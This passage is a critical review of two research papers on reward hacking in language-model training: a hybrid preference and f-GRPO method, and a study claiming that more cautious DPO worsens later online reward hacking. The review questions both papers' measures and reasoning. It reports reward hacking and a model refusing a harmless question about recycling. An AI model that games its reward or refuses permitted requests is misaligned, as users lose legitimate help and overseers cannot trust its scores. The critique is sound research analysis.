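Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, combine direct preference training with reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model. Their starting point is GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Their variant, f-GRPO, estimates a divergence between the above-average and below-average answers. f-HAL then mixes two losses:

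$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-GRPO}}$$

The preference loss uses the implicit reward, and $\lambda$ sets its share. In the safety experiments, Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models to refuse harmful requests, using a small DeBERTa reward model for the reinforcement learning part. Their total score averages resistance to attacks and general ability. The table shows this score averaged over the six divergences they tried.

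| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO only (λ = 0) | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Hybrid f-HAL (λ = 0.5) | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| Preferences only (λ = 1) | 58.3 | 48.4 |

Haldar and colleagues conclude that the hybrid reduces reward hacking. It scored far higher than reinforcement learning alone, but so did training on preferences alone, so the preference data can account for nearly all of the improvement. The evidence of hacking is also indirect. After GRPO, the 1.5B model refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, while the hybrid model answered. The refusal shows what hacking could look like, but the researchers didn't plot the learned reward against an independent measure of quality.

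### When caution seems to backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more cautious DPO training made reward hacking worse in a later online phase. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each resulting model on GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct final answers.

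Their measure of hacking, the Goodhart gap, is the proxy reward minus the true reward, after each is divided by its value at the start of the online phase. They add up the gap over the periods of training when it is positive, which gives totals of 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing $\beta$.

Three totals would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the study reports no error bars. The measure is a bigger problem. The gap was negative most of the time, which means true performance had grown more than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as the proxy overestimating performance. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million, which requires dividing by a starting value very close to zero. If measured accuracy started at exactly zero, a later accuracy of about 36% would produce a gap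 of this size, and that would be an improvement rather than hacking.

The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high $\beta$ reduces the variety of the model's answers, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward easier to exploit. But the entropy of the three DPO models was nearly the same, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-$\beta$ model gained entropy online. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, not further away. Only the disagreement among the reward models rose with $\beta$, as the explanation requires. The paper states a proposition that entropy can't increase with $\beta$, but its own proof derives the opposite. (The proof also omits a term for the reference policy, so it is valid only if that policy is uniform.)

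The design is also confounded because the online phase's penalty for moving away from the DPO model is proportional to $\beta$, so the three runs differed in both phases. Separating the effects of the two phases would require the same online penalty for every model and several runs at each $\beta$. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more values of $\beta$ and other models. Their question is still reasonable, because a policy trained conservatively against one reward estimate may later train against another with different errors. It is unknown whether χPO or IS-DPO would make a policy safer to train further online.
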